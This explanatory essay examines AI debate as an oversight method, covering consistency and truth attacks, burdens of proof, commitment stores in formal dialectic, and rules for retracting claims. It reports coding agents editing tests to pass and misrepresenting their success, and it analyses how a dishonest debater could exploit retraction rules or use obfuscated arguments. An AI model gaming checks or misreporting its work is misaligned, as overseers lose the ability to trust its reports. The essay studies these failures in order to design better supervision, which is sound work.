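# Burden of proof, consistency attacks and truth attacks in AI debate

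## How AI debate works and the two rules in question

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for the supervisor to answer or check alone. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge decides who won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the method, and other researchers have since proposed many versions of it. The designer of a debate has to decide how the judge should weigh consistency attacks, which show that an opponent has contradicted itself, and truth attacks, which show that something the opponent asserted is false. The designer also has to set the burden of proof, the rule for which side loses on a point if nobody establishes it.

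### Why a supervisor might want a debate

Developers shape much of an AI system's behavior by rewarding the outputs that people or automatic checks approve of. This works when better outputs get more approval. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a human supervisor can contribute. For some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, a person can demonstrate and the system can imitate. For others, such as a robot's backflip, a person can only recognize a good performance. In a third group, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, even with an explanation attached. A developer could train a second system to point out flaws, but an alleged flaw may itself be hard to judge, and so may the objection to it. In debate, the systems keep exchanging objections until they reach a point the judge can decide.

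Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many small choices, some governed by rules that nobody wrote into the task, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the finished paper very hard to judge directly. Automatic checks can also fail. Li and colleagues note that coding agents in slightly misconfigured training environments often cheat, for instance by editing the tests so that they always pass. In ordinary use, the research group Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents.

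In the usual alternative to debate, a person reads one model's answer, perhaps asks it some questions, and decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this has the structure of consultancy, the comparison condition in debate experiments, in which one model argues to the judge without an opponent. The judge in consultancy learns of a flaw only by finding it or getting the model to reveal it, while debate adds an opponent that gains by exposing it.

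### One debate, step by step

In Irving and colleagues' version, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "choose whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater towards whatever wins more often. After training, the debaters can simply give users their answers without debating. Human judges don't have to read every training debate, because developers can train another model to predict their verdicts.

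Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate as soon as they felt sure would have stopped too early, perhaps twice, so the debate runs until one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. If Alice had responded to Bob's answer by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost immediately, because her opening answer is a commitment. A commitment is a statement that a debater has asserted or conceded and can be held to, whether or not the debater believes it.

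Irving and colleagues admit that this is an unnatural way to talk, since people in a real discussion learn from each other and change their minds. They accept this because a debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and the judge can treat that path as evidence about the whole tree only if each debater picked its best line of argument and stayed on it. For the same reason, a debater needs to show a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments and can leave the others unanswered, whereas competitive human debaters lose credit for doing so.

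AI debate depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, they expect both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at any Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. They treat the claim as empirical, to be tested in each setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit before play began, but 74.4% when the liar could wait to see which false digit the pixels might support. With four pixels the gap was wider, at 85.2% against 59.7%.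 Much of the honest player's advantage therefore came from making the liar commit to one digit. The experiment also favored the honest player because neither player could misreport a pixel. Both players were search programs with assigned roles, so the result provides some evidence about the game but little about whether a trained system would choose to be honest.

Critics of the early protocols found obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate. When a lie rests on such an argument, refuting it is harder than telling it. Li and colleagues describe later protocols that avoid the problem for limited classes of questions. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) offered the guess that debate improves on strong judges and makes weak ones worse. Some recent results loosely fit that guess. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments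 Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge from about 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

### Contradiction and falsehood

Suppose an AI system has written an update to an online shop's software, and the supervisor wants to know whether the update is safe to release. The system answers that it is, but a second system disagrees. This is a proposer-critic debate, in which one model offers an answer and the other says whether the answer is wrong and why. As evidence, the proposer reports that all tests passed. A few statements later, while explaining how it finished so quickly, it mentions that it skipped the payment tests.

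The critic can now point out that the two statements conflict. This is an internal critique, or consistency attack, and it uses only the opponent's own commitments. The critic can also run the payment tests and show the judge that one fails. This is an external critique, or truth attack, which uses evidence from outside the opponent's position to show that a claim is false. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* covers both when it describes a judge checking an argument for "self consistency and consistency with human-checkable facts".

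The internal critique is cheap, since the judge needs nothing beyond the transcript. What it proves is limited. A skipped test has not passed, so the two statements cannot both be true. To go on and conclude that "all tests passed" is the false one, the judge would need to know that the proposer really did skip the payment tests, and so far only the proposer's word supports that. Three different histories fit the record:

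- The payment tests ran and passed, and the remark about skipping them was a mistake. The update may be fine.
- The proposer skipped the payment tests. Nobody knows whether payments work.
- The payment tests ran and failed. Both statements are false.

John Cooper raises the same difficulty about Socrates in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998). Socrates would ask someone to state a thesis, then draw out other opinions that conflicted with it. When Euthyphro defined the pious as whatever pleases all the gods and then accepted ideas that contradicted this, Socrates concluded that the definition was false. Cooper objects that at least one of Euthyphro's statements had to be false, and possibly all of them, but the contradiction alone could not show which. Socrates also concluded that a person who contradicts himself does not know what he is talking about.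 A judge might reasonably think the same of a proposer who contradicts itself, but an unreliable proposer can still be right about the update.

An inconsistent defense can contain a good one. In an example from *Inconsistent Commitments and Commitment to Inconsistencies* (Krabbe, 1990), Sue accuses Bill of leaving a greasy spot on her book. Bill replies that he never borrowed the book, that the spot was already there, and that he returned it spotless. Together these claims make a bad argument, but any one of them would clear Bill if he could back it up. Krabbe, who studies the rules of argument, thinks inconsistency should not automatically lose a dispute. Part of the problem is practical, because contradictions can lie deep inside a complicated position, and no mechanical test can find them all if the language is expressive enough.

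The contradiction also doesn't prove the critic's answer. The critic has weakened a reason to think the update is safe, but hasn't given a reason to think it is unsafe. Still, an internal critique can force the proposer to reveal useful information. *The Reasonableness Of Retracting A Standpoint In A Political Interview* (2010) describes an accusation of inconsistency as a demand that the accused retract one of two conflicting commitments. If the proposer retracts the remark about skipping, it has to defend the claim that the payment tests ran, which the critic can check. It might instead say that by "all tests" it meant all the tests it ran, which removes the contradiction but admits that nobody tested payments.

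The judge learns more from the external critique. If the critic runs the payment tests on the same version of the update and a purchase fails, the judge knows that "all tests passed" is the false claim. The failure also counts heavily against the answer, because a shop should not release an update that leaves it unable to take payments. How much a failure counts against the answer depends on which test failed. A failed test for the color of an icon would also refute "all tests passed", but it would have little bearing on whether the update is safe.

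All this assumes that the judge can check the failure. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. Two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether it shows heads or tails if the judge never sees it. In the software case, the judge must be able to rerun the test or read a log that neither debater could have edited. Otherwise the judge has only one debater's claim that the test failed and the other's claim that it passed.

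A judge that can check claims may not do so. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran proposer-critic debates on programming and logic problems, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy in three of five model pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less after the critic spoke, treating the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarize. Five pairings are too few to separate these two causes, but the second should concern anyone who relies on external critique.

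The two attacks often work together. OpenAI's 2018 announcement, *AI safety via debate*, describes a game in which two players see a photograph and the judge does not. The honest player says that a spot in the photograph is a cat's green eye. The liar, who has claimed the animal is a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. The honest player answers that grass would show green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle around the spot. Objections like this limit what the liar can claim until the dispute comes down to a single pixel, which the honest player then reveals. In OpenAI's informal games, the honest player tended to win.

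### The verdict when the arguments settle nothing

Debates have a length limit, and some will reach it with the main question still open. The judge must return a verdict anyway, so every debate has a default verdict for when the arguments settle nothing, whether or not its designers chose one. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* quotes the nineteenth-century writer Richard Whately, who said that a claim with a presumption in its favor "must stand good till some sufficient reason is adduced against it". The opposite default is that a claim is rejected until someone proves it. For the claim that the update is safe, the two defaults give these results.

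| State of the debate at the end | The claim stands unless refuted | The claim falls unless proved |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer says all tests passed, shows no results, and the critic finds no flaw | Release | Do not release |
| The critic shows the contradiction and the proposer does not resolve it | Release | Do not release |
| The critic reports a failed payment test that the judge cannot check | Release | Do not release |
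| The critic shows a failed payment test that the judge can check | Do not release | Do not release |
| The judge can check results showing that every test passed, and these satisfy the standard for release | Release | Release |

In the second row, the effect of a contradiction depends on the default verdict. If the claim is rejected unless proved, the internal critique is enough to stop the release, because the proposer's proof relied on the tests and the judge can no longer trust what the proposer said about them. If the claim is accepted unless refuted, the critic also has to run the payment tests. Presuming every unrefuted statement true would give the judge no guidance here, since the judge would have to accept both that all tests passed and that the proposer skipped some.

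Unequal consequences of error are a reason to prefer one default in a case like this. Releasing a broken update could stop the shop from taking money, while holding back a good one would only delay an improvement. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* argues that when an action would be extremely risky if some claim were false, people should usually demand stronger evidence for the claim than against it. This means raising the standard of proof, which is how sure the judge must be before the side with the burden has met it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that over the long run inaction is usually a safe fallback, though not for a driver whose brakes have failed. Elasky and colleagues observe another asymmetry in training, where accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

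However, a critic who wins whenever the proposer fails to prove its case can win by doubting everything. An honest proposer with a true answer but a short word limit may then lose to a critic who has found nothing wrong. Irving and colleagues see a version of this problem in debates about hard questions. They want judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if the debater convincingly justifies it, because debate is useless if the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything. Declaring a tie avoids rewarding either side for an unsettled question, but the company still has to decide what to do with the update.

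A supervisor can use the verdict in a zero-sum debate both to train the players and to judge the original question, but a verdict that is useful for training may not answer the question. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges punish misleading behavior once the other player has exposed it, even when the original question stays unanswered. In the software case, the proposer would then lose and the critic would win. This may be sensible training, but the supervisor would be wrong to conclude from the critic's win that the update is unsafe.

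Designers can also set different defaults for the answer and for the statements made during the debate. In the photograph game, each player may reveal one pixel, and Irving and colleagues treat a player who doesn't challenge a claim about a pixel's color as admitting that it is true. That default is fair because a challenge takes almost no effort. In the software debate, a judge could likewise accept the proposer's undisputed statement that the login tests passed, and still require proof that the whole update is safe. But if the critic has no access to the payment system, its silence about payments doesn't mean it agrees. Treating that silence as an admission would reward the proposer for making claims the critic cannot check.

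## Dialogue systems that record what each speaker has committed to

To hold a debater to its words, a judge needs rules for which statements still count and what the debater must do when two of them conflict. Logicians have been writing such rules since the Middle Ages. The modern study of these rules, called formal dialectic, began with the Australian logician Charles Hamblin. *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) quotes his 1970 book *Fallacies*, which defines a dialectical system as "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues". Most of these systems give each speaker a commitment store, a running public record of that speaker's commitments.

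### Staying consistent from a false start

In the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, students of logic held disputations called obligationes. In the most widely discussed type, an opponent posits a statement, which both people may know is false, and the respondent accepts a duty to grant it. The opponent then proposes further statements, and the respondent must grant, deny or doubt each one before hearing the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* gives the rules of Walter Burley, whose account was more or less the standard one. The respondent must grant a statement that follows from the starting statement and the answers so far, and deny one that conflicts with them. If a statement does neither, the respondent answers from knowledge of the real world.

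Suppose the opponent posits that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania, and then proposes that Atlanta lies south of the Mason-Dixon Line, Pennsylvania's southern border. The respondent grants this because it is true and nothing said so far settles it. The respondent must then also grant that the capital of Pennsylvania lies south of the line. If the opponent instead asks about the capital first, the respondent denies that it lies south of the line, because the real capital doesn't, and must then deny that Atlanta does. Changing the order of the questions reverses both answers, although the respondent follows the rules correctly each time.

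Under Burley's rules, the respondent can always avoid contradiction and win unless the starting statement is itself contradictory. Pavlova (2017), in *What Hamblin’s Formal Dialectic Tells About the Medieval Logical Disputation*, credits this result to the logician Catarina Dutilh Novaes. It should worry anyone who hopes that consistency attacks will expose false answers in AI debate, because a false answer that could have been true has some consistent defense, and a skilled enough liar can find it. Liars may still contradict themselves more often than honest debaters, because they have to invent details, but that depends on how actual debaters behave, which logic alone can't establish.

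A clever opponent can also control which conclusions the respondent must grant. Suppose the starting statement is "all tests passed", and the respondent knows that one test failed. The opponent proposes, "Either not all tests passed, or the update is safe." The respondent grants this because the first half is true. The starting statement and this concession together imply "the update is safe", so the respondent must grant that too. The opponent could have obtained "the update is unsafe" in the same way. The Encyclopedia explains that an opponent who starts from a known falsehood can get the respondent to concede anything logically consistent with it.

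Roger Swyneshed, writing in the 1330s, suggested comparing each new statement with the starting statement alone. The order of questions then doesn't matter, and the respondent never has to change an answer. Under Burley's rules, by contrast, a respondent may have to doubt a statement early on and grant it later. The drawback of Swyneshed's approach is that a respondent may have to grant statements that cannot all be true. For example, a respondent sitting in Oxford who has accepted "you are in Rome or you are running" must grant that statement as well as "you are not in Rome" and "you are not running". Stephen Read, a historian of logic, notes that Swyneshed's respondent may also grant two statements and deny their conjunction, although Read finds the theory less radical than it first appears.

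An AI debate needs a similar decision about which conflicts count. A judge that looks only for conflicts with the debater's main answer will miss contradictions among the debater's reasons. If the judge instead compares all of the debater's statements with each other, the debater's record will depend partly on the order in which its opponent asked the questions.

*Medieval Disputationes de obligationibus as formal dialogue systems* (Uckelman, 2013) models the medieval disputants' exchanges as a way of checking whether a statement is consistent. The disputants were not trying to find out facts. Uckelman notes that Hamblin cited these exchanges as an inspiration for his work.

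### Hamblin's two stores

Hamblin's best-known system has two speakers, White and Black, who take turns and each have a store of commitments. *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (Walton, 2011) lists five kinds of move. A speaker can assert a statement, which adds it to their store, or say "no commitment", which removes it. A speaker can also ask whether a statement is true, ask why it is true, or demand that the other speaker resolve a conflict. A speaker who is asked why a statement is true can withdraw it or support it with another statement, B, and the claim that if B is true, the original is too.

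A speaker who has committed to both a statement and its denial must withdraw one of them when the other speaker says "resolve". *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) illustrates this with a man who says he never answers questions. When the questioner gets him to agree that this was his answer to a question, he changes "never" to "sometimes". The transcript shows which statement he should give up, because it contains the answer that makes his first statement false. This will seldom happen in an AI debate, because few of the contradictions will be about the debate itself.

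A speaker can be committed to a claim he does not believe. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) gives the example of a defendant who publicly maintains his innocence while knowing he is guilty. Under Hamblin's rules, he is bound by what he has said, and nobody has to guess what he believes. This is useful in AI debate because a judge can read the transcript much more easily than it can find out what a model believes.

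Hamblin also wrote a game version of the obligationes, and Pavlova compares it with the dialogue system to show how allowing withdrawals changes a dialogue. In the game, only the respondent has a commitment store, and nothing in it can be withdrawn. The game has a definite end, and respondents lose if they contradict themselves. The dialogue system has two stores and allows withdrawals, but it has no winner and may never end.

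### The software update in Mackenzie's system

Mackenzie (1979), in *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems*, developed Hamblin's approach into a system called DC. Moore and Hobbes (1996), in *Computational Uses of Philosophical Dialogue Theories*, set out its rules in slightly amended form. Both speakers' commitment stores start empty. Whatever one speaker states enters both stores, so a listener who doesn't object counts as accepting it. Asking "why?" about a statement replaces it with a challenge in the challenger's own store. If a speaker answers a challenge to Q by stating P, both stores gain P and "if P, then Q". A speaker may demand that a conflict be resolved only when it is immediate, roughly meaning that both speakers can see it in one step of reasoning.

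The table shows how the software-update debate proceeds under these rules. "Safe" is the claim that the update is safe to release, "Passed" that all tests passed, and "Skipped" that the proposer skipped the payment tests. An arrow means "if, then".

| Move | Proposer's store | Critic's store |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The proposer states that the update is safe | Safe | Safe |
| 2. The critic asks why | Safe | Why Safe? |
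| 3. The proposer states that all tests passed | Safe; Passed; Passed → Safe | Why Safe?; Passed; Passed → Safe |
| 4. The critic declines to commit to that | Safe; Passed; Passed → Safe | Why Safe?; Passed → Safe |
| 5. The proposer mentions skipping the payment tests | Safe; Passed; Passed → Safe; Skipped | Why Safe?; Passed → Safe; Skipped |
| 6. The critic asks whether skipping them means that not all tests passed | Safe; Passed; Passed → Safe; Skipped | Why Safe?; Passed → Safe; Skipped |
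| 7. The proposer agrees that it does | Safe; Passed; Passed → Safe; Skipped; Skipped → not Passed | Why Safe?; Passed → Safe; Skipped; Skipped → not Passed |
| 8. The critic demands a resolution | Safe; Passed; Passed → Safe; Skipped; Skipped → not Passed | Why Safe?; Passed → Safe; Skipped; Skipped → not Passed |
| 9. The proposer withdraws the remark about skipping tests | Safe; Passed; Passed → Safe; Skipped → not Passed | Why Safe?; Passed → Safe; Skipped; Skipped → not Passed |

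At move 4 the critic has to respond, because silence would commit it to "all tests passed". At moves 6 and 7 the critic gets the proposer to accept the link between skipping tests and not passing them. Mackenzie might have let the critic omit this step, since he counted a link as immediate if people would find it bizarre to doubt. Where the link is less obvious, requiring the proposer to accept it first protects honest debaters from a charge of inconsistency that rests on a long and doubtful chain of reasoning. It also gives a judge short steps to check. The drawback is that a debater isn't penalized for a hidden contradiction until the critic has exposed it.

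The ending is less satisfactory, partly because DC has no rule that favors the true statement over the false one. The proposer made its store consistent again by withdrawing the remark about skipping tests, but it could equally have withdrawn "all tests passed". It would then still be asserting that the update is safe, without the only reason it had given. The critic's store also still contains "Skipped", which the critic knows only from the proposer. If the proposer now asks "why?", the critic must defend the claim or drop it. A dishonest proposer could therefore admit something, take it back, and then demand proof of it.

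Moore and Hobbes had people use DC to argue about capital punishment through linked computer terminals. Participants mostly understood the moves and rarely broke the rules, but none could accurately report afterwards what the two stores contained. Later versions of the software displayed the stores on screen. Language models may or may not be able to track commitments unaided, but designers can show a judge the stores so that it doesn't have to. Some participants also disliked having to answer with a bare yes, no or "no commitment". A judge in an AI debate should let a debater qualify an answer before accusing it of contradicting itself.

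### Arguing from an opponent's concessions

The critic in the table built its attack from things the proposer had said. Philosophers called this arguing ad hominem before the phrase came to mean a personal attack. Hitchcock's *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* traces the older sense from Aristotle through Aquinas and Galileo to John Locke. Aristotle distinguished absolute proof from proof relative to a particular person. Locke described arguing ad hominem as pressing someone "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". The person must then accept the conclusion, take back a concession or dispute the inference.

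Hitchcock considers such arguments legitimate but "of limited probative value". They show what the opponent has to accept, but the opponent's concessions may be false. According to Hitchcock, the nineteenth-century writer Richard Whately was apparently the first logician to speak of an ad hominem fallacy, by which he meant presenting such an argument as if it had proved its conclusion to everyone. In Whately's example, critics call a hunter barbaric for killing harmless animals for amusement, and the hunter asks why they eat meat. Whately thought this a fair reply, since the critics then have to explain how killing for food differs from killing for sport. But the reply doesn't show that hunting is acceptable, and a vegetarian could ignore it.

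The judge in an AI debate is in much the same position as the vegetarian. The proposer's concessions bind the proposer but not the judge, who has conceded nothing. If the critic shows that the proposer's statements imply that the update is unsafe, the proposer can no longer consistently call it safe. But the judge should conclude that it is unsafe only if there is independent reason to believe those statements.

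Van Laar (2006) goes further in *Confrontational Manoeuvring By Pointing Out A Pragmatic Inconsistency*, arguing that an inconsistency does not directly harm someone defending a thesis. In his model of discussion, the defender has to show that the thesis follows from the critic's own concessions. A contradiction among those concessions would therefore defeat the critic, but the defender's argument may be unaffected if the defender's own statements contradict each other.

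Van Laar allows three indirect ways in which inconsistency can hurt a speaker's case. The most relevant to AI debate arises when the defender asks people to take its word for something. A speaker who contradicts itself is either insincere or confused, so its word is less reliable. The contradiction in the software debate would therefore matter much less if the judge had the complete test log and did not have to rely on the proposer's word. The second arises when a speaker both defends its own view and attacks someone else's, because the attack needs consistent premises. Both debaters are in this position when each has proposed an answer. The third is that inconsistency may suggest a speaker is too insincere or incompetent to argue properly, which van Laar considers somewhat plausible but in need of further support.

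### What it costs to take something back

Hamblin's and Mackenzie's systems let speakers withdraw statements fairly freely. Walton and Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), looked for rules that would let people change their minds without making discussion impossible. They distinguish assertions, which a speaker must defend if challenged, from concessions, which the other side may use as premises but the speaker need not defend. Speakers can retract statements, within limits, in their "permissive" dialogues but not in their "rigorous" ones, which are used to examine what follows logically from statements already recorded.

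In a later account of their work, Krabbe explains why some retraction has to be possible. A discussion that starts with a disagreement can end in agreement only if someone gives up a claim or a doubt. A person who never retracts anything, even when faced with a convincing argument, is not discussing reasonably. But retractions can wreck a discussion. In one of Krabbe's examples, someone agrees that a witness is trustworthy but, on hearing that they must therefore accept the witness's statement, says that perhaps the witness isn't trustworthy after all. His remedy is to make retraction "just a bit costly", with consequences that depend on what the speaker takes back.

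| What the speaker takes back | Do the rules allow it? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The main thesis | Yes | The speaker loses that dispute |
| A reason given for the thesis | Yes, without explanation, except in a fully rigorous dialogue | The argument that relied on the reason falls, along with anything offered in support of that reason |
| A free concession | In a permissive dialogue | The speaker can't go on using the same statement as a premise of its own |
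| A presumption, such as that an almanac is usually reliable | Yes, with a justification | The speaker takes on the burden of proof |
| A principle both sides agreed to hold fixed | No | Rejecting it ends the dialogue |

The second row describes what Walton and Krabbe call an internal stability adjustment. If the proposer argued that the update is safe because all the tests passed and the tests cover everything important, then withdrawing "all tests passed" removes the whole argument, and the critic needn't keep attacking the other half. After a comment from the computer scientist Chris Reed, Krabbe limited the rule to reasons that depend on each other. If two reasons support the same conclusion independently, withdrawing one should not remove the other.

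A related rule requires a speaker who has granted all the premises of the other side's argument to accept its conclusion or withdraw a premise. In an example from Prakken, Black's concessions come to imply White's thesis. Black then withdraws one of them, and the dialogue ends with no winner. If every premise is easy to withdraw, a determined speaker can avoid almost any conclusion this way. The rule has force only when withdrawing a premise would damage the speaker's own case, requires justification, or is not allowed.

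To break a stalemate, either speaker can move a single inference into a rigorous dialogue. Suppose the proposer accepts that it skipped the payment tests and that company policy forbids releasing an update with skipped tests, but won't accept that policy forbids this release. The critic can insist on debating that one step, during which the proposer can't retract either premise. If the critic wins, the proposer must accept the conclusion and can withdraw that acceptance later only by retracting one of the premises. A similar procedure seems well suited to AI debate, since it limits the ban on retraction to a small question that a judge can follow.

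Walton and Krabbe also extend "commitment" to views that a speaker has never stated in the dialogue. Others can only infer these "dark-side" commitments from the speaker's background and behavior, and the speaker may be unaware of them. In Krabbe's example, Peter tells Olga that she has always trusted the almanac and that her whole position depends on it. She admits this, and from then on she can't take it back. The idea is that one benefit of discussion is bringing people's deeper convictions to light, and that a speaker who abandons such a conviction has started a different conversation.

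This rule looks dangerous for AI debate. If the proposer has run payment tests before every earlier release, the critic could reasonably cite those logs as a sign that the proposer considers the tests necessary. But the proposer might, for example, have been following an instruction that applied only to those releases. Van Laar insists that actions only suggest commitments and that people must have a chance to explain them. A judge should treat a debater's past behavior as evidence to argue about, and hold the debater only to statements it has made or accepted. Prakken also sets dark-side commitments aside because they are hard to model in a computer.

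### What carries over to AI debate

The written record carries over easily to AI debate, and so does the duty to resolve a conflict once the opponent has shown it. Neither requires the judge to know the answer. Other parts of an AI debate, including the judge, have no counterpart in these systems. Prakken distinguishes pure persuasion, where the speakers' own commitments decide who wins, from dialogues in which a third party can decide, as in a trial. In Walton and Krabbe's dialogues, which are pure persuasion, the defender wins if the critic accepts the thesis, and the critic wins if the defender retracts it. Two AI systems rewarded for winning would have no reason to accept or retract the thesis, so every debate would run to its time limit without a result.

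These systems also do not test whether a claim is true. Some of the systems in Prakken's review include a body of fixed knowledge that nobody may dispute, such as the laws that apply to a court case, but Mackenzie's and Walton and Krabbe's do not. If the proposer says that all tests passed and the critic accepts it, both stores will contain the claim even if a test failed. Walton and Krabbe's permissive dialogue also has no move for presenting a counterargument. A critic who had run the payment tests and seen one fail could introduce the result only to support a separate thesis of its own, such as that the update is unsafe.

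The rules also do little about lying. Prakken describes a group of systems, from researchers in Toulouse and Liverpool, that address sincerity. In these systems, a "thoughtful" speaker may assert something only if its own beliefs, together with what the other side has said, support an argument for it that survives the counterarguments. This would rule out many lies, but enforcing it requires access to the speaker's beliefs, and a judge with reliable access to a model's beliefs would have less need of a debate. Prakken also notes that in many systems a speaker can avoid losing by asking "why?" forever. One of his remedies is a third party who can tell the challenger to prove the opposite. This brings back a judge and the question of who has to prove what.

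### Free, forbidden and costly retraction

If debaters can retract claims without penalty, a dishonest debater can make a false claim and drop it when the opponent objects. The claim helps if nobody catches it and doesn't hurt the debater otherwise, so training would tend to encourage such claims. Forbidding retraction prevents this but also penalizes honest debaters for their mistakes. A proposer who wrongly said that it had skipped the payment tests would have to defend the error or accept a contradiction. Pavlova gives a related example from Hamblin's version of the obligationes, where the respondent must accept a set of background facts and the starting statement in a single move. In her example, these conflict once a piece of common knowledge is added, so the respondent, who can't retract anything, has lost before answering any questions.

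The case for strictly forbidding retraction is strongest for the main answer. Irving and colleagues' debaters lose if they switch answers, much as Krabbe's speakers lose if they retract their thesis. For the reasons supporting the answer, Krabbe's graded penalties seem better than either banning retraction or allowing it freely. A proposer that retracts "all tests passed" loses the argument built on it but can offer another, which is roughly what an honest debater with a better argument would want.

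However, these penalties don't deter the proposer in the software debate from withdrawing a damaging admission. Its argument fails if it withdraws "all tests passed", but it can withdraw the remark about skipped tests without weakening its case, because no part of its case rested on that remark. A proposer trying to win will therefore take back the admission and keep the helpful claim, whichever of them is true. Krabbe says that speakers needn't justify withdrawing an assertion, because by withdrawing it they give in to the opponent. That makes sense when the withdrawal weakens their own case, but a proposer that withdraws an admission isn't giving in to anyone.

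A better rule for such cases, adapted from Krabbe's treatment of presumptions, would require a debater to justify taking back a statement that hurts its case. A proposer that said by mistake that it had skipped the payment tests could then show the log of those tests, which wouldn't exist if it had really skipped them. If neither side has access to a log, the judge should leave the question open, because an honest slip and a lie would look the same. Nobody in this literature tried such a rule on debaters who were rewarded for winning, so the case for it rests on reasoning alone.

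Krabbe's rules don't reduce the penalty when a debater corrects itself before anyone objects. A liar who sees an attack coming could exploit such a reduction. In the table, the critic's question at move 6 gave the proposer warning. Prakken observes that cross-examiners avoid giving warning by hiding where their questions lead. In his example, a witness says that the suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, then whether the day fell in the summer holiday, and only then whether students aren't all away at that time. Questioning separate copies of an AI debater, none of which can see the others' answers, would make it even harder for the debater to anticipate an attack and correct itself first.

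## Who has to prove what, in argumentation theory and in law

A judge may know exactly what each debater is committed to and still not know which of them must prove a disputed point. Courts constantly face this problem because they must reach a verdict even when the evidence leaves them in doubt. Lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean several things, and Prakken and Sartor distinguish three of them in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (2009).

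### Producing evidence, persuading, and having to answer

The burden of production is the duty to offer some evidence on a point. The evidence only has to be good enough that reasonable people could disagree about the point. A party that offers less loses on that point immediately, and the jury never considers it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the jury, and it matters only once all the evidence is in. If the jurors are still in doubt then, the party with this burden loses. "Burden of proof" without qualification usually means the burden of persuasion.

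A party has the tactical burden whenever it would probably lose if the trial stopped at that moment. It then has reason to offer more evidence or argument, though the law does not require it to.

In Prakken and Sartor's example of a murder trial, the prosecution must prove that the defendant killed the victim and intended to. Once it has done so, the defendant has the tactical burden. To plead self-defense, the defendant must also meet a burden of production, perhaps by calling a witness who says that the victim was threatening the defendant with a knife. The defendant doesn't have to prove self-defense, because the prosecution has to persuade the jury that there was none. The prosecution therefore calls a witness who says the defendant had time to run away, and the defense replies that this witness was a friend of the victim. The tactical burden shifts to the other side with each of these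 moves, while the burden of persuasion stays with the prosecution.

Civil courts often divide the burdens differently. Suppose a man sues to enforce a contract, and the woman who accepted his offer says she was insane at the time. She has to both produce evidence of her insanity and persuade the court of it. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she loses, whereas the murder defendant would win.

In the software debate, suppose the proposer has the burden of persuading the judge that the update is safe. When the critic points out the contradiction about the payment tests, the proposer takes on a tactical burden. If the proposer then produces a convincing test log, the tactical burden passes to the critic. The critic only has to restore enough doubt, for example by showing that the log comes from an older version. A judge who confused the tactical burden with the burden of persuasion might expect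 the critic to prove that the update is unsafe.

The murder trial also suggests how to deal with a critic who tries to win by doubting everything. The judge could give the critic a burden of production for each objection. The critic could meet it by pointing out that the log has no entry for the payment tests, but not by saying that there might be a fault in the payment code. Once the critic had met this burden, the proposer would have to persuade the judge that the objection fails. This would protect an honest proposer from having to answer every imaginable doubt, without requiring the critic to prove a fault it can only partly see.

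Prakken and Sartor describe two further burdens that would be easy to adopt in AI debate. Under Dutch and Italian civil procedure, a judge must accept a factual claim that the other side doesn't contest, even without evidence. Dutch procedure also requires each side to raise its main claims and exceptions at the first opportunity. A similar rule would stop a critic from saving its best objection for a final turn that the proposer cannot answer.

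### What a critic has to back up

Whether a critic has to prove anything depends on the kind of criticism it makes. Krabbe and van Laar, in *The Ways Of Criticism* (2010), distinguish a bare challenge from two kinds of denial, which can use the same words. A critic who says "not P" as a weak denial means only that the other side won't be able to make a convincing case for P, while a strong denial commits the critic to defending "not P".

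| Move | What the critic means | What the critic owes |
|---|---|---|
| Bare challenge | "Why is the update safe?" | Nothing; the proposer must give an argument |
| Weak denial | "You won't be able to show that it is safe" | An explanation of why it expects the proposer to fail |
| Strong denial | "It is unsafe, and I can show it" | Proof, if the proposer asks for it |

The explanation that goes with a weak denial can be brief, because critics may not fully know why they reached their assessment. If the proposer answers the explanation, the weak denial loses its force.

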